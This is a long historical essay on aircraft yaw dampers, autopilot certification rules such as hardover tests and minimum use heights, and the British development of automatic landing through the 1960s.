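Campbell and McKinney argued for fixing the airframe. They said that designers chose the shape of an aircraft for other reasons and considered its oscillations only when it was too late to change much. If that continued, every aircraft of this type would need an artificial stabilizer. The US armed services were already worried about the added weight, complexity and cost, and especially about maintenance.

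They also calculated how much a designer could gain by starting earlier. Concentrating weight near the fuselage, which makes the aircraft resist rolling less, helped most. When they cut the weight's effective distance from the roll axis by about a third, probably the practical limit, the swing of the fighter with the 45-degree wing halved in about 5 seconds at 50,000 feet instead of 71.

That is an impressive improvement, but the change would have been hard to make on the B-47 or the 707, which carried heavy engines out along their wings. Pilots might not have liked it either, since Campbell and McKinney note that it makes an aircraft roll more for each degree of yaw, and that pilots seem to find such oscillations more objectionable. Their other main recommendation, less sweep and a longer wing, would have reduced speed, which was the reason for sweeping the wing.

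A bigger fin is the obvious alternative to a yaw damper, but it has drawbacks. Campbell and McKinney found that it also makes the aircraft swing faster, so even if the swings shrink to half their size sooner, there aren't necessarily fewer of them. Cook and colleagues objected that a bigger fin catches more of every side gust, and that on a large aircraft adding area eventually brings little improvement, if any. A bigger fin can also worsen the spiral instability described in the previous section. A contributor to *Mystery of Yaw Damper* (2013), an online discussion among aviation professionals, says that most airframe changes that reduce Dutch roll worsen some other aspect of handling, while a working damper makes the problem disappear.

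A pilot in another online discussion, *Interviews with D P Davies on certificating aircraft*, recalls that crews had to switch off the yaw damper on BOAC's 707-436 for take-off and landing. It was a parallel damper, which moves the pilot's pedals along with the rudder. Boeing could leave off the lower fin on later 707s with a series damper, which leaves the pedals still, as in the patent. If this recollection is right, the British demand was reasonable for the aircraft that Davies tested, because a damper that is switched off for landing can't make up for poor stability during it. But the pilot also remembers a mild, continuous tendency to Dutch roll despite the extra fin area, and another contributor, who also flew the type, thinks the British changes made the 707 less safe overall.

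Boeing eventually did both, adding fin area and improving the dampers. Almost 60 years later, the company again used automation to correct an airframe's handling, with the MCAS trim system on the 737 MAX.

### When switching off is no longer safe

Switching off a failed system is safe only if the aircraft flies acceptably without it. That is less likely when the aircraft relies on stability augmentation, the general name for systems like the yaw damper that supply stability the airframe lacks. A damper therefore has to avoid moving the rudder wrongly and also keep working.

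These two aims conflict. A 5-degree limit and a quick disconnection protect the crew against a hardover, but every unnecessary disconnection takes away the damping. A second damper protects against that loss. Suppose a damper fails once in 1,000 hours, which gives it a 0.5 per cent chance of failing on a five-hour flight. If two dampers fail independently, the chance of losing both on the same flight is 1 in 40,000. In a fleet of 100 airliners, each making 600 such flights a year, both dampers would still fail on one or two flights a year. No regulator could accept a crash each time, so the aircraft must remain controllable with neither damper working, even if it flies badly.

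The same figures show why airlines need rules on dispatch, the decision to let an aircraft depart with something broken. If one damper has failed before take-off, the chance of flying without any damping rises from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 200. A dispatch rule can ground the aircraft until mechanics repair the damper, or allow the flight under restrictions.

An altitude limit is one such restriction, which works because denser air restores some of the damping. For the 45-degree wing in Campbell and McKinney's calculations, descending from 50,000 feet to sea level at the same lift coefficient cuts the time an oscillation takes to fall to half its amplitude from 71 seconds to 8.6. Flying slowly requires a higher lift coefficient, which reduces the damping of a swept-wing aircraft, so a crew with a failed damper may need a higher minimum speed as well as a lower maximum altitude.

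But every flight has to slow down to land, which takes a high lift coefficient. At sea level, the same fighter takes about 36 seconds to halve its swing at a lift coefficient of 0.8, four times as long as at 0.46. The crew can descend out of the thin air, but they still need the high lift coefficient on the approach, when they have to line up accurately with a runway.

*A Flight Investigation to Determine the Lateral Oscillatory Damping Acceptable* describes an experiment on how little damping a pilot can accept during a landing approach. Engineers fitted an F-86E, a swept-wing fighter, with servos on the ailerons and rudder that could make it behave like a more or less stable aircraft. Test pilots from NASA, the US Air Force and a manufacturer then flew landing approaches and rated the handling. The researchers looked for the damping that pilots wanted in normal use, but paid particular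 attention to what they could accept in an emergency, after the stability augmentation had failed. A designer can rely on the damper to meet the first standard as long as the bare airframe meets the second.

Dependence on these systems grew as they became more reliable. *B-52 stability augmentation system reliability* reports on a later system, fitted to nearly 300 American bombers, that damped pitch and yaw and actively controlled structural bending. Over more than 300,000 flight hours, it was about as reliable in service as in the test programme. In *The Boeing/Bendix Automatic Landing System for the 707 Aircraft*, Schoenman and Doniger (1965) list the yaw damper, autopilot and automatic throttle among the major elements of the airliner's automatic landing system.

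## 1947 to 1965: Rules that kept the autopilot weaker than the pilot

Crews who had come to depend on the yaw damper could still switch off the autopilot and fly by hand, and American regulators based their autopilot rules on that. Their technical standards for autopilots go back to 1947, according to the FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2012). A typical autopilot of the time had one channel, a single path from sensors through computer to servo. It lacked the duplicate parts and self-tests that could have caught a dangerous fault (FAA, *Autopilot Engagement Requirements Working Group*, 1991).

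The manufacturer therefore had to show that a pilot could notice a failure, overcome or disconnect the autopilot, and recover before the aircraft came to harm. It didn't have to prove that the autopilot would rarely fail. If a pilot could recover from the worst effect of any single fault, it mattered much less how often faults occurred or what caused them.

The rule for airliners was section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The old text, reproduced in the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), said that the autopilot must not produce hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions, "assuming that corrective action begins within a reasonable period of time". Because of that assumption, an autopilot could comply with the rule and still kill an inattentive crew. The wording is almost the same in *Revisions to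 Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1958), published by the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration.

### Limits on force and travel

Designers can make a fault harmless by limiting how hard the servo can pull. A slip clutch does this with a friction joint between the servo motor and the drum that winds the control cable. Above a set torque the joint slips, so the motor turns without pulling the cable any harder.

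cable force = clutch torque ÷ drum radius

With its clutch set to 100 inch-pounds, a servo can pull the cable with 50 pounds of force if its pulley has a 2-inch radius, or 100 pounds if the radius is 1 inch. This is presumably why the Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Civil Aeronautics Manual 4b* (1956) called for the aircraft's official specification to list the size of the servo pulley, along with the upper and lower limits on the servo's stall force, the most it can exert.

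The stronger an autopilot's servo, the more violently it can maneuver the aircraft. Suppose a pilot must pull with 40 pounds of force for each extra *g*. A servo that can apply the equivalent of 40 pounds at the control column can take the aircraft from its normal 1 *g* to 0 or 2 *g*. With 80 pounds, it could reach −1 or 3 *g*, and −1 *g* would throw anyone without a seat belt against the ceiling.

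The designer can instead limit travel, as Boeing's engineers did by holding their yaw damper to 5 degrees of rudder. Unlike a force limit, a travel limit allows the same deflection at every speed, so one that is safe at high speed may leave too little control at low speed. But hydraulically powered controls need some limit besides force, because the hydraulics carry the air load and even a weak servo could command full deflection.

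### Overpowering and disconnecting

Under the 1956 policy, a test pilot could recover either by overpowering the autopilot or by pressing an emergency disconnect button. If the control wheel had no button, the pilot had to be able to overpower the servo and the resulting air loads at every approved speed. The force required could not exceed 50 pounds in pitch, 30 pounds at the rim of the wheel in roll, and 150 pounds on the rudder pedals.

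By May 1958 the regulations required a quick-release control on both pilots' wheels, on the side away from the throttles, so a pilot with one hand on the throttles could press it without taking the other off the wheel. This button had become the main safeguard on newer airliners by the time the FAA issued *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968). That document kept the three force limits only for aircraft that had no button and were certificated under rules from before 12 August 1957.

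Overpowering the autopilot has the advantage of being instinctive. A pilot who feels the nose drop will pull back before working out why. But the pilot then has to keep pulling until someone disconnects the autopilot. A disconnect button removes the autopilot's force, provided that the pilot recognises an autopilot fault and the release works.

The rule for large helicopters, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations, still requires an autopilot that "can be overpowered by one pilot" and a means for each pilot to disengage it. The old airliner rule covered only disengagement. Overpowering an autopilot can itself be dangerous. The FAA revised the airliner rule in 2006 partly because of a fatal 1999 upset that began when a pilot pulled on the controls before disengaging the autopilot, according to AINonline's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards*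 (2006).

### Deliberate hardovers

Manufacturers had to show in flight that a pilot could recover from an autopilot failure. The Civil Aeronautics Administration wanted them to feed the autopilot a false signal equal to the worst effect of any single failure, in climb, cruise and descent. If one failure could disturb several axes, the test had to disturb them all at once. After instruments registered that the aircraft had begun to respond, the pilot waited three seconds. He then had to recover while keeping the load between 0 and 2 *g* and the speed below the aircraft's maximum. The load could exceed 2 *g* if analysis had shown that the structure would withstand it. On an approach the delay was one second, presumably because pilots watch the aircraft more closely near the ground.

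The delay matters a great deal. Suppose a fault in pitch immediately takes the aircraft from level flight at 1 *g* to 0 *g*, and the pilot then immediately pulls 2 *g*. The aircraft falls freely during the delay, and stopping the descent takes as much time and height again. In total,

height lost = *g* × delay²

With a three-second delay, the aircraft loses about 290 feet, and with a one-second delay, about 32. A weaker servo also reduces the loss. If the fault can only take the aircraft to 0.5 *g*, the loss after three seconds is about 110 feet.

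In 1968 the FAA acknowledged a flaw in the way testers had timed the delay. They had counted it from the moment an accelerometer or other test instrument registered the aircraft's response, but an airline pilot has no such instrument and first has to notice that something is wrong. The agency kept the delays of three seconds and one second but now counted them from the pilot's recognition of the fault. If recognition takes a second, the real delay in the cruise is four seconds, and the loss in the example grows from 290 feet to 515. On an approach the real delay is two seconds, and the loss grows from 32 feet to 129.

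The FAA also wanted testers to introduce faults during approaches without warning the pilot. It added tests in turns, for which the earlier policy had set no procedure.

Even so, a hardover is a poor test of whether a crew will notice a fault, because it is so violent. A roll of half a degree per second may be too gentle to feel, yet in cloud it can bank an aircraft 30 degrees in a minute. According to the FAA's 2004 proposal, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 1992 that the FAA add guidance on such slow failures. The 1968 procedure also excluded mechanical failures of the gyroscope that senses pitch and roll, so "any single failure" did not cover every failure.

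### The cost of a weak servo

If a servo is weak enough that a fault can't do harm, it may also be too weak to do its job. The Civil Aeronautics Administration therefore tested that the autopilot could control the aircraft adequately with the servo at its weakest, and that a fault would be harmless with the servo at its strongest. Maintenance then had to keep the servo's strength within that range.

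Sometimes there may be no room between them. In the aircraft that needs 40 pounds for each extra *g*, a level turn at 25 degrees of bank takes only about 4 pounds, but extending the flaps might produce a steady load of 30 pounds until somebody retrims. If the servo must never exceed 40 pounds and its clutch varies by 20 per cent either way, the clutch can't be set higher than about 33 pounds. It could then slip at 27 pounds, too little to hold the nose against the load from the flaps. Even a clutch that slips at exactly 40 pounds would leave only 10 pounds for gusts.

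This made autopilots less useful in rough air, when tired pilots most wanted help. The FAA expected autopilots to work in turbulence, but let manufacturers put a limitation in the flight manual if they didn't.

Automatic trim uses a slow motor to take over the steady load, which leaves the servo's limited force free for gusts and manoeuvres. But it also gives the autopilot a second, potentially stronger way to move the aircraft, and one that could run away, as described in the first section. The 1956 policy therefore required that no failure of the trim system create a hazard in either automatic or manual flight.

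### How altitude loss became a legal minimum

The manufacturer had to enter the greatest altitude loss from the hardover tests in the aircraft's flight manual. Airlines then had to use that number to work out how low their crews could fly with the autopilot engaged. The formulas are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum altitudes for use of autopilot*. En route, including climb and descent, the minimum height above the terrain was

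the higher of 500 feet or 2 × altitude loss

An autopilot that loses 300 feet in a malfunction therefore has a minimum use height of 600 feet. One that loses 200 feet has a minimum of 500, because twice the loss is only 400.

Because the height lost grows with the square of the pilot's delay, twice the height allows only about 40 per cent more time. A pilot tested with a three-second delay could take a little over four seconds before using up the whole margin, assuming flat ground with no obstacles.

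The approach rules allowed lower heights, especially with a coupler, which connects the autopilot to the ILS beams. For example, a manual might list an altitude loss of 300 feet in the cruise and 100 feet on an approach with a decision height of 200 feet.

| Phase of flight | Minimum use height | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| En route | The higher of 500 feet or twice the cruise loss | 600 feet |
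| Instrument approach without a coupler | The higher of twice the approach loss or 50 feet below the decision height | 200 feet |
| ILS approach with a coupler, in poor weather | The approach loss plus 50 feet | 150 feet |
| ILS approach with a coupler, in good weather | The higher of the approach loss or 50 feet | 100 feet |

Manufacturers had a strong reason to reduce the altitude loss on an approach, because the autopilot could stay engaged down to 100 feet in cloud only if the loss was no more than 50 feet. En route, they gained nothing by reducing it below 250 feet, because the 500-foot minimum applied anyway.

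The FAA took over these minimum heights from the older Civil Air Regulations in 1964 without substantive change. When it planned to rewrite the rule in 2012, it still proposed to keep the en route formula.

### Why the argument stops above the ground

Close to the runway, the pilot has little time to respond to a fault. The table gives the longest the pilot can wait after a fault and still avoid the ground. The figures are for an aircraft descending at 12 feet per second, as on a normal ILS approach, with the pilot pulling 2 *g* to recover, as before.

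| Height at the time of the fault | Longest delay if the fault takes the aircraft to 0 *g* | Longest delay if it takes the aircraft to 0.5 *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 2.1 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| 100 feet | 1.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 50 feet | 0.9 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 20 feet | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

If the stronger kind of fault occurs below about 60 feet, the aircraft hits the ground even if the pilot reacts within the one second assumed in the tests. A weaker servo gives the pilot more time, but at 20 feet he still has to react in less than a second.

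The margin in the approach rule was also smaller than it looked. In this example, a one-second delay leaves the aircraft about 30 feet below the glideslope when it levels off, so the rule would allow the coupled autopilot down to 80 feet in cloud. But the flight manual listed only the distance below the glideslope, which slopes down toward the runway. An aircraft that suffers the fault at 80 feet descends about 58 feet before it levels off, leaving 22. If the pilot takes another quarter of a second to react, the aircraft hits the ground. Few real faults would be this abrupt, but the rules were meant to cover the worst one.

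Even if the altitude loss were zero, the formulas would also give a coupled autopilot a minimum use height of 50 feet in cloud. The FAA's 1968 test procedures were more lenient near the ground. Below 80 per cent of the decision height, the test pilot could look outside and recover immediately after recognising the fault. That may be reasonable when the crew can see the runway, but it doesn't help in thick fog.

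Designers also couldn't solve the problem by making the servo even weaker. To land the aircraft, an autopilot must be able to raise the nose in the flare, and a servo strong enough to do that can also push the nose down. In November 1965, the Federal Aviation Agency's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Automatic Pilot* opened the way to automatic touchdowns, but only for systems that lost no altitude after a malfunction, so the equipment had to deal with a fault before the pilot could.

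## 1937 to 1961: The first automatic landings

While these rules kept airlines from using autopilots near the runway, experimenters were already landing aircraft automatically. The US Army had made the first two automatic landings on 23 August 1937, within an hour of each other, near Dayton, Ohio. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Autolanding*, the crew were Captains Carl Crane and George Holloman and a civilian engineer, Raymond Stout. They flew a Fokker C-14B, a single-engined transport with a top speed of 137 miles an hour (220 kilometres an hour).

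Radio-Craft's *Short-Wave Radio Lands Army Plane Without Human Aid!* (1937) explains the method. Four trucks stood in a line leading to the landing field. Each carried a radio transmitter for the aircraft to steer towards, and a marker transmitter that the aircraft could receive only when it was almost overhead. The pilot flew to a chosen altitude within 20 miles of the field and closed a single switch. The Sperry autopilot then held the altitude and steered for the truck farthest from the field. As the aircraft passed over each truck, the marker signal retuned the receiver to the next one. After the last truck, a motor set the throttle for a steady descent. When the wheels touched, switches on the landing gear idled the engine and applied the brakes.

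The team behind the first automatic landing adapted old equipment from other projects and bought some of the materials with their own money, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *First Automatic Airplane Landing*. The Army didn't pursue fully automatic landing afterward.

The system had no flare, so the aircraft kept descending at the same rate until it reached the ground. Only a slow aircraft can tolerate this. At 60 miles an hour on a 3-degree slope, an aircraft descends at about 4.6 feet per second. An airliner at about 157 miles an hour descends the same slope at 12 feet per second. Because energy grows with the square of speed, its landing gear must absorb nearly seven times as much energy per kilogram.

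British experimenters also landed a Boeing 247D automatically without a flare in early 1945, at Defford, an RAF airfield in western England. They used the SCS 51, an American radio beam system that led to the ILS. The landing reportedly took place in complete darkness, though accounts differ on the details, according to *The development of Automatic Landing*. The American C-54 that crossed the Atlantic automatically in 1947 followed a similar beam down to land. One of its pilots, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947*, said that some touchdowns "could very easily have been classified as hard landings" and that the Air Force had chosen the C-54 because its landing gear could take them.

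### Why the British chose automation

Britain set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946 at two airfields in Suffolk, with staff from the RAE and from the government's radar laboratory. One of BLEU's engineers explained the unit's reasoning in the radar laboratory's journal (Taylor, 1945, *Automatic Blind Landing*; the surviving copy is also dated April 1948).

With the SCS 51, a skilful pilot could descend to 200 to 250 feet, about 1,200 yards short of touchdown, before he had to see the ground. A better display might have helped him go lower, and people often suggested showing the pilot a picture of the runway through the fog. But a sharp picture needs either short waves or a big antenna, and fog blocks waves that are too short. A radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength and a 1-metre antenna, for example, blurs together objects less than about 30 metres apart at a range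 of 1 kilometre, so it could barely separate the two edges of a runway.

Without a picture, a pilot landing blind has to read several instruments and combine the readings into control movements. Taylor described the pilot as a network that could amplify, differentiate, integrate or ignore its signals as the occasion required. Electrical equipment could do all of this, so it seemed logical to connect the radio signals directly to the autopilot. But Taylor wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether a box working to fixed laws could replace the pilot's judgement about when to do each.

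### Making an autopilot follow a beam

Wartime autopilots flew poorly at landing speeds, where the controls are less effective and have to move further to correct the same error. The American autopilot that BLEU tried first moved the ailerons at most about 1 degree for each degree of roll, which wasn't enough. BLEU then switched to the British Smith's Mark IX, which allowed higher gains but had a different weakness.

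Like other autopilots that work from the rate of rotation, the Mark IX could develop an error in its level reference. A pendulum corrected this error in straight flight but could not do so in a turn, because of the same problem Sperry had faced 30 years earlier, so the aircraft could come out of the turn with one wing low. BLEU adjusted the autopilot so that, at approach speed, a turn produced no sideslip as long as the level reference was correct. Any sideslip then almost certainly meant that the reference was wrong, so the engineers fed the signal from a sideslip pendulum to the ailerons.

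The autopilot also had to follow the beam without weaving across it. If it banked the aircraft towards the beam by 1 degree for every 10 metres between them, the aircraft would accelerate sideways until it reached the beam. An aircraft that started 30 metres to the left would reach the beam moving sideways at almost 4 metres per second, and continue until it was 30 metres to the right. In theory it would weave like this for ever, completing a cycle every 48 seconds. Any lag in the autopilot would make the weave grow.

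The cure is a rate term, like the one that damps an aircraft's rotation:

bank towards the beam = *K* × (distance from the beam + *T* × rate of change of that distance)

With *T* set to 10 seconds, the autopilot does not bank an aircraft that is 30 metres from the beam and closing at 3 metres per second, because 30 − 10 × 3 = 0. If the aircraft is closing faster, the autopilot banks it away from the beam to slow its approach. The aircraft in the example now overshoots by about 2 metres instead of 30.

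BLEU's engineers struggled to measure the rate. They could calculate it from how fast the beam signal was changing, but this exaggerates every wobble in the beam. If reflections shift the signal by 3 metres each way every 6 seconds, the rate term in the example produces commands to bank about 3 degrees left and right. They could also use the aircraft's heading, since an aircraft pointing towards the beam is normally moving towards it. Taylor reported the best results with heading, but crosswinds cause errors. In a crosswind of 5 metres per second, an airliner must point about 4 degrees into the wind to fly along the beam. The autopilot treats those 4 degrees as movement towards the beam, so in the example the aircraft settles 50 metres downwind. A slow adjustment to the heading target corrects for a steady wind, but the wind often changes as the aircraft descends. Taylor therefore thought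 a smooth rate signal from the beam would be better in the long run.

### What 100 approaches showed

BLEU recorded 100 automatic approaches at Woodbridge, one of its two airfields. The probable error, the distance that half the errors should fall within, was 16 yards from the runway centreline. Taylor attributed 11 yards of this to the beam and 12 to the aircraft's control. (Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 11 and 12 make about 16.)

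That was accurate enough for an approach, but not nearly accurate enough for a landing. If the errors followed a normal distribution, as Taylor assumed, about 3 aircraft in 10 would have been beyond the edge of a runway 50 yards wide. Better autopilots alone couldn't have solved this, because even with perfect control, the beam's error would have put 1 aircraft in 8 off the side.

Beam accuracy was still a problem 16 years later. *The problem of improving the British Instrument Landing System localizer* (Beresford and Asteraki, 1961) suggested that accuracy had to improve threefold before aircraft could use the beam for landing.

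### Cables, altimeters and the order of events

BLEU added two aids of its own for the last part of the landing: a magnetic leader cable for steering left and right, and a radio altimeter for height (Shayler, 1961, *Radio guidance elements of the B.L.E.U. automatic landing system for aircraft*).

The leader cable system used two cables, one on each side of the runway, which carried alternating current and produced magnetic fields that the aircraft detected. The field of a long straight cable weakens in proportion to distance. If the cables are 150 metres apart and a low-flying aircraft is 5 metres right of the centreline, it is 70 metres from one cable and 80 from the other, so the nearer signal is about 14 per cent stronger. The cable signals indicated distance from the centreline, whereas the ILS beam indicated an angle, so with the cables the autopilot's response didn't sharpen as the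 aircraft got closer. Buildings didn't reflect the field as they did the radio beam. But the cables ran for about a mile, and many airports had no room for them.

An ordinary altimeter measures air pressure, and an error of one millibar, a thousandth of normal sea-level pressure, makes its reading wrong by nearly 30 feet. The radio altimeter transmitted a signal of steadily changing frequency towards the ground. By the time the echo returned, the transmitter's frequency had changed, and the difference between the two frequencies was proportional to the height. BLEU's improved version could distinguish heights 2 feet apart near the ground.

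The radio altimeter measured height above whatever was directly below, including any ditch or bank before the runway. An aircraft at 100 feet on a 3-degree slope is about 1,900 feet from the point where the slope meets the runway. At 50 feet it is about 950 feet away, which normally puts it near the start of the runway, where the ground is flat. This may be why BLEU had the autopilot stop following the glideslope before it started the flare. For the 4 to 8 seconds in between, the autopilot held the aircraft's pitch attitude, which kept its descent rate roughly constant.

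The table's sequence comes from *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), the Blind Landing Experimental Unit's briefing for newsreel companies, and its heights come from *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* (1970). The exact heights varied between aircraft.

| Height | What happened |
|---|---|
| Down to 300 feet | The autopilot followed the ILS beams, and an automatic throttle held the airspeed |
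| 300 feet | An automatic switch began to bring in the landing equipment, stage by stage |
| 150 to 100 feet | The autopilot stopped following the glideslope and held its pitch attitude |
| About 50 feet | The flare began, and the throttles slowly closed |
| About 20 feet | The autopilot turned the nose to line up with the runway |
| Touchdown | The pilot disengaged the system and steered along the runway by instruments |

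The turn at 20 feet removed the drift angle, the few degrees by which an aircraft points into a crosswind. Without this turn, the wheels would meet the runway at an angle and put a side load on the landing gear. The autopilot had to wait until just before touchdown to make it, because once the nose lines up with the runway, the wind begins to push the aircraft off the centreline.

### The flare law

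People had been trying to replace the pilot's judgement of the flare since the First World War. In 1916 British naval aviators tested a weight hung on a cord below the aircraft. When the weight hit the ground, the cord went slack and a red lamp lit, signalling the pilot to raise the nose. In *Fog Landings for Airliners*, Stewart recalls flying boats that landed automatically around the end of the war, using a hanging stick that triggered the elevator. If he is right, the Army's claim to have made the first automatic landing in 1937 holds only for a complete automatic approach and landing.

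A stick or a weight marks a single height. The elevator then moves by the same amount whether the aircraft is descending quickly or slowly. BLEU wanted the descent to slow continuously, so that the aircraft's rate of descent was always in proportion to its height:

rate of descent = *H* ÷ *k*

where *H* is the height and *k* is a time in seconds. The rate of descent is −d*H*/d*t*, the rate at which height decreases, so this is the same as

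*H* + *k* d*H*/d*t* = 0

The radio altimeter supplied both terms. If their sum was above zero, the aircraft was descending too slowly for its height and the autopilot lowered the nose. If it was below zero, the autopilot raised the nose. The resulting path is an exponential curve:

*H* = *H*₀ e^(−*t*/*k*)

where *H*₀ is the height at which the flare starts. Such an aircraft never lands. Each time its height halves, so does its rate of descent, so it always needs the same time again to halve its height once more. With *k* = 4.5 seconds, an aircraft that starts the flare at 50 feet is still 11 inches up after 18 seconds, and at 70 metres per second it has used more than a kilometre of runway.

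The remedy is to aim below the runway. Taylor gave 2 feet per second as a safe rate of descent at touchdown and 4.5 seconds as the most satisfactory value of *k*. Multiplying them gives a bias of 9 feet:

*H* + 9 + *k* d*H*/d*t* = 0

The curve now levels out 9 feet below the runway, so the aircraft touches down before reaching the level part. At 50 feet above the runway, it descends at 59 ÷ 4.5, or about 13 feet per second. At touchdown, it descends at 9 ÷ 4.5, or 2 feet per second. The flare takes 4.5 × ln(59 ÷ 9), or about 8.5 seconds.

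| Seconds after the flare starts | Height without the bias | Height with the bias | Rate of descent with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 feet | 50 feet | 13.1 feet per second |
| 2 | 32 feet | 29 feet | 8.4 feet per second |
| 4 | 21 feet | 15 feet | 5.4 feet per second |
| 6 | 13 feet | 7 feet | 3.5 feet per second |
| 8.5 | 8 feet | 0 | 2.0 feet per second |

The bias also makes the landing less sensitive to altimeter errors. If the altimeter reads 2 feet too low, an aircraft without the bias levels off 2 feet above the runway and floats. With the bias, it touches down at 1.6 feet per second, about a second late. In that second it travels 70 metres along the runway. A larger bias reduces the variation in where the aircraft lands but makes the landing firmer, so the designer has to choose between consistency and gentleness.

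BLEU analysed manual landings and found that pilots also follow an exponential path, but with a *k* of only about 1.5 seconds. A pilot descending at 12 feet per second therefore starts the flare at about 20 feet and pulls about a quarter of a *g*. The automatic flare started much higher and needed less than a tenth of a *g*. A slow flare probably suited the autopilot because it had more time to correct errors and never had to pull hard close to the ground. The autopilot's *k* hardly changed afterwards. *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* gives the rate of descent as one-fifth of the height, which makes *k* 5 seconds.

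### From the first demonstration to 2,000 landings

BLEU first demonstrated the complete system, including the automatic throttle, on 3 July 1950. Some accounts say the aircraft was a Varsity trainer, but Roy Easson, a scientist who worked at BLEU from 1955 to 1958, says in *The development of Automatic Landing* that it was a de Havilland Devon. The Devon is more likely, because he dates the Varsity's first fully automatic approach and landing to 11 November 1954.

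Automatic landing had a low priority in the early 1950s, while BLEU worked on runway lighting and on landing fighters quickly. In 1954 the RAF asked for the system on its nuclear bombers, which had to operate in any weather. BLEU fitted it to a Canberra jet bomber, but progress stopped in April 1956 when the unit lost the use of Woodbridge, which had the only suitable leader cable.

The next Canberra needed a lot of adjustment, according to Easson's logbook. In early 1958 it sometimes landed on its nose wheel first. By June he called a landing on the main wheels "not bad", and on 20 August he recorded "hands and feet off". By October, BLEU had made more than 2,000 automatic landings, mostly in Canberras and Varsities.

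Few of these landings can have been in thick fog. Easson made none in fog in either type of aircraft, and recalls that BLEU's fog flying in the early 1950s was mostly in the Devon (*The development of Automatic Landing*). The lack of fog matters less than it might seem, because an autopilot that follows cables and radio signals doesn't need to see, and it often faces stronger winds on clear days than on foggy ones. But a pilot who can see the runway can rescue a bad landing, so the tests provided little evidence of what would happen if the system failed in fog.

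BLEU lost two aircraft during these years, neither because of the landing system. In August 1953 a Canberra crash-landed after both engines failed, possibly because of a fuel leak, and nobody was seriously hurt. In September 1956 another Canberra had an engine failure on its way back from tests and crashed on the approach to Martlesham Heath, BLEU's other Suffolk airfield. The crash killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Les Coe, and Joe Birkle, the scientist in charge of the project. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) also mentions a hard landing that collapsed the landing gear of an Avro Anson. It presents this as a mishap of the automatic landing work but gives no cause.

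In *Blind Landing*, a paper for navigators, BLEU's superintendent, Charnley (1959), wrote that the system's performance was "much better than that obtained in manual landings in good visibility". This was better than BLEU needed, since the system only had to land aircraft when pilots could not. But the comparison measured accuracy only when the system was working. Charnley called safety and reliability the outstanding problem for airlines, because the system had a single channel and one fault could disable it. Even 2,000 landings without a failure would have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that failures occurred in fewer than about 1 in 670 landings.

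The system first entered operational use in 1961, when the RAF accepted it for its Vulcan bombers. Crews don't seem to have used it much. Years later, a Vulcan pilot told a visitor to his cockpit that nobody on the squadron knew what the automatic landing switches were for.

### The American objection

American officials preferred to keep the pilot "in the loop", flying the aircraft by hand with better displays. According to Ferrier, the FAA was developing a system that used small radio beacons along both sides of the runway to show its outline on a cockpit screen. Autopilots had been limited near the ground because the pilot had to notice a failure and then take over, which isn't necessary when the pilot is already flying. BLEU had considered a similar display and rejected it because it gave the pilot limited information and a lot more work.

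Some Americans were open to automation. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's *Preliminary Evaluation of the Bell Aircraft Automatic Landing System* (1957) tested a design in which a radar on the ground tracked the aircraft and a computer beside it sent corrections to the autopilot. This put the most complicated equipment on the ground, whereas BLEU put it in the aircraft.

The FAA bought a Douglas DC-7, a four-engined airliner, to try the British system, and sent it to BLEU's new base at Bedford in October 1961. By the following May it had made about 320 automatic landings, some with leader cable and some with only the ILS for steering. Easson writes that these trials and others at Atlantic City convinced the FAA to strongly support automatic landing from then on.

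That account may give the trials too much credit. Thompson's *FAA DC-7B N464* quotes a 1962 report in an aviation history journal that the FAA already considered the system's ability to land an aircraft proved. The agency wanted to learn what the pilot should do while the system was landing. Ferrier adds that the FAA kept working on its own alternative for some time. The trials probably did more to change the American view of how pilot and autopilot should divide the work than to change anyone's mind about whether an autopilot could land.

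*Evaluation of the BLEU Automatic Landing System*, by the FAA's evaluators Vice and Muir, found that the DC-7 made consistent automatic landings of good quality. It also found that a directional localizer, whose narrower beam causes fewer reflections, steered the plane about as well as the leader cable. Airports therefore did not need to bury cables, and the system could use improved versions of the ILS they already had.

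Their third finding supported part of the American objection. In extremely poor visibility, the DC-7's instruments weren't good enough for the crew to monitor the landing. A pilot had about half a second to respond to a severe fault at 20 feet, and in fog the instruments might not show it in time. The equipment therefore had to detect faults that the crew couldn't, but BLEU's system had only a single channel, with nothing to check its output against.

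## 1959 to 1968: Redundancy that let an autopilot land with passengers

BLEU's single-channel system could land an aircraft, but a severe fault near the ground could cause a crash before the pilot had time to react. British engineers and regulators responded by changing what a manufacturer had to prove. The equipment itself now had to make a failure harmless, whereas before it was enough that the pilot could correct it. The manufacturer also had to calculate how often the equipment would be unable to do this.

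### One fatal accident in ten million landings

In late 1958, British European Airways (BEA) decided that its future Trident jets should eventually be able to land in any weather. According to McKinlay's *The Flight Development of a Production Automatic Landing System* (1963), Smiths, whose autopilots BLEU had used, took on the work. BOAC wanted automatic landing for its VC10s and chose a rival system from Elliott Brothers. By 1959, figures from autopilots in airline service suggested that no single-channel system would be safe enough.

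The Air Registration Board set the standard at no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, according to Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10*. Engineers usually explain the number by saying that the board wanted the automatic system to be ten times safer than airliners of the 1950s, which had very roughly one fatal landing accident in every million landings.

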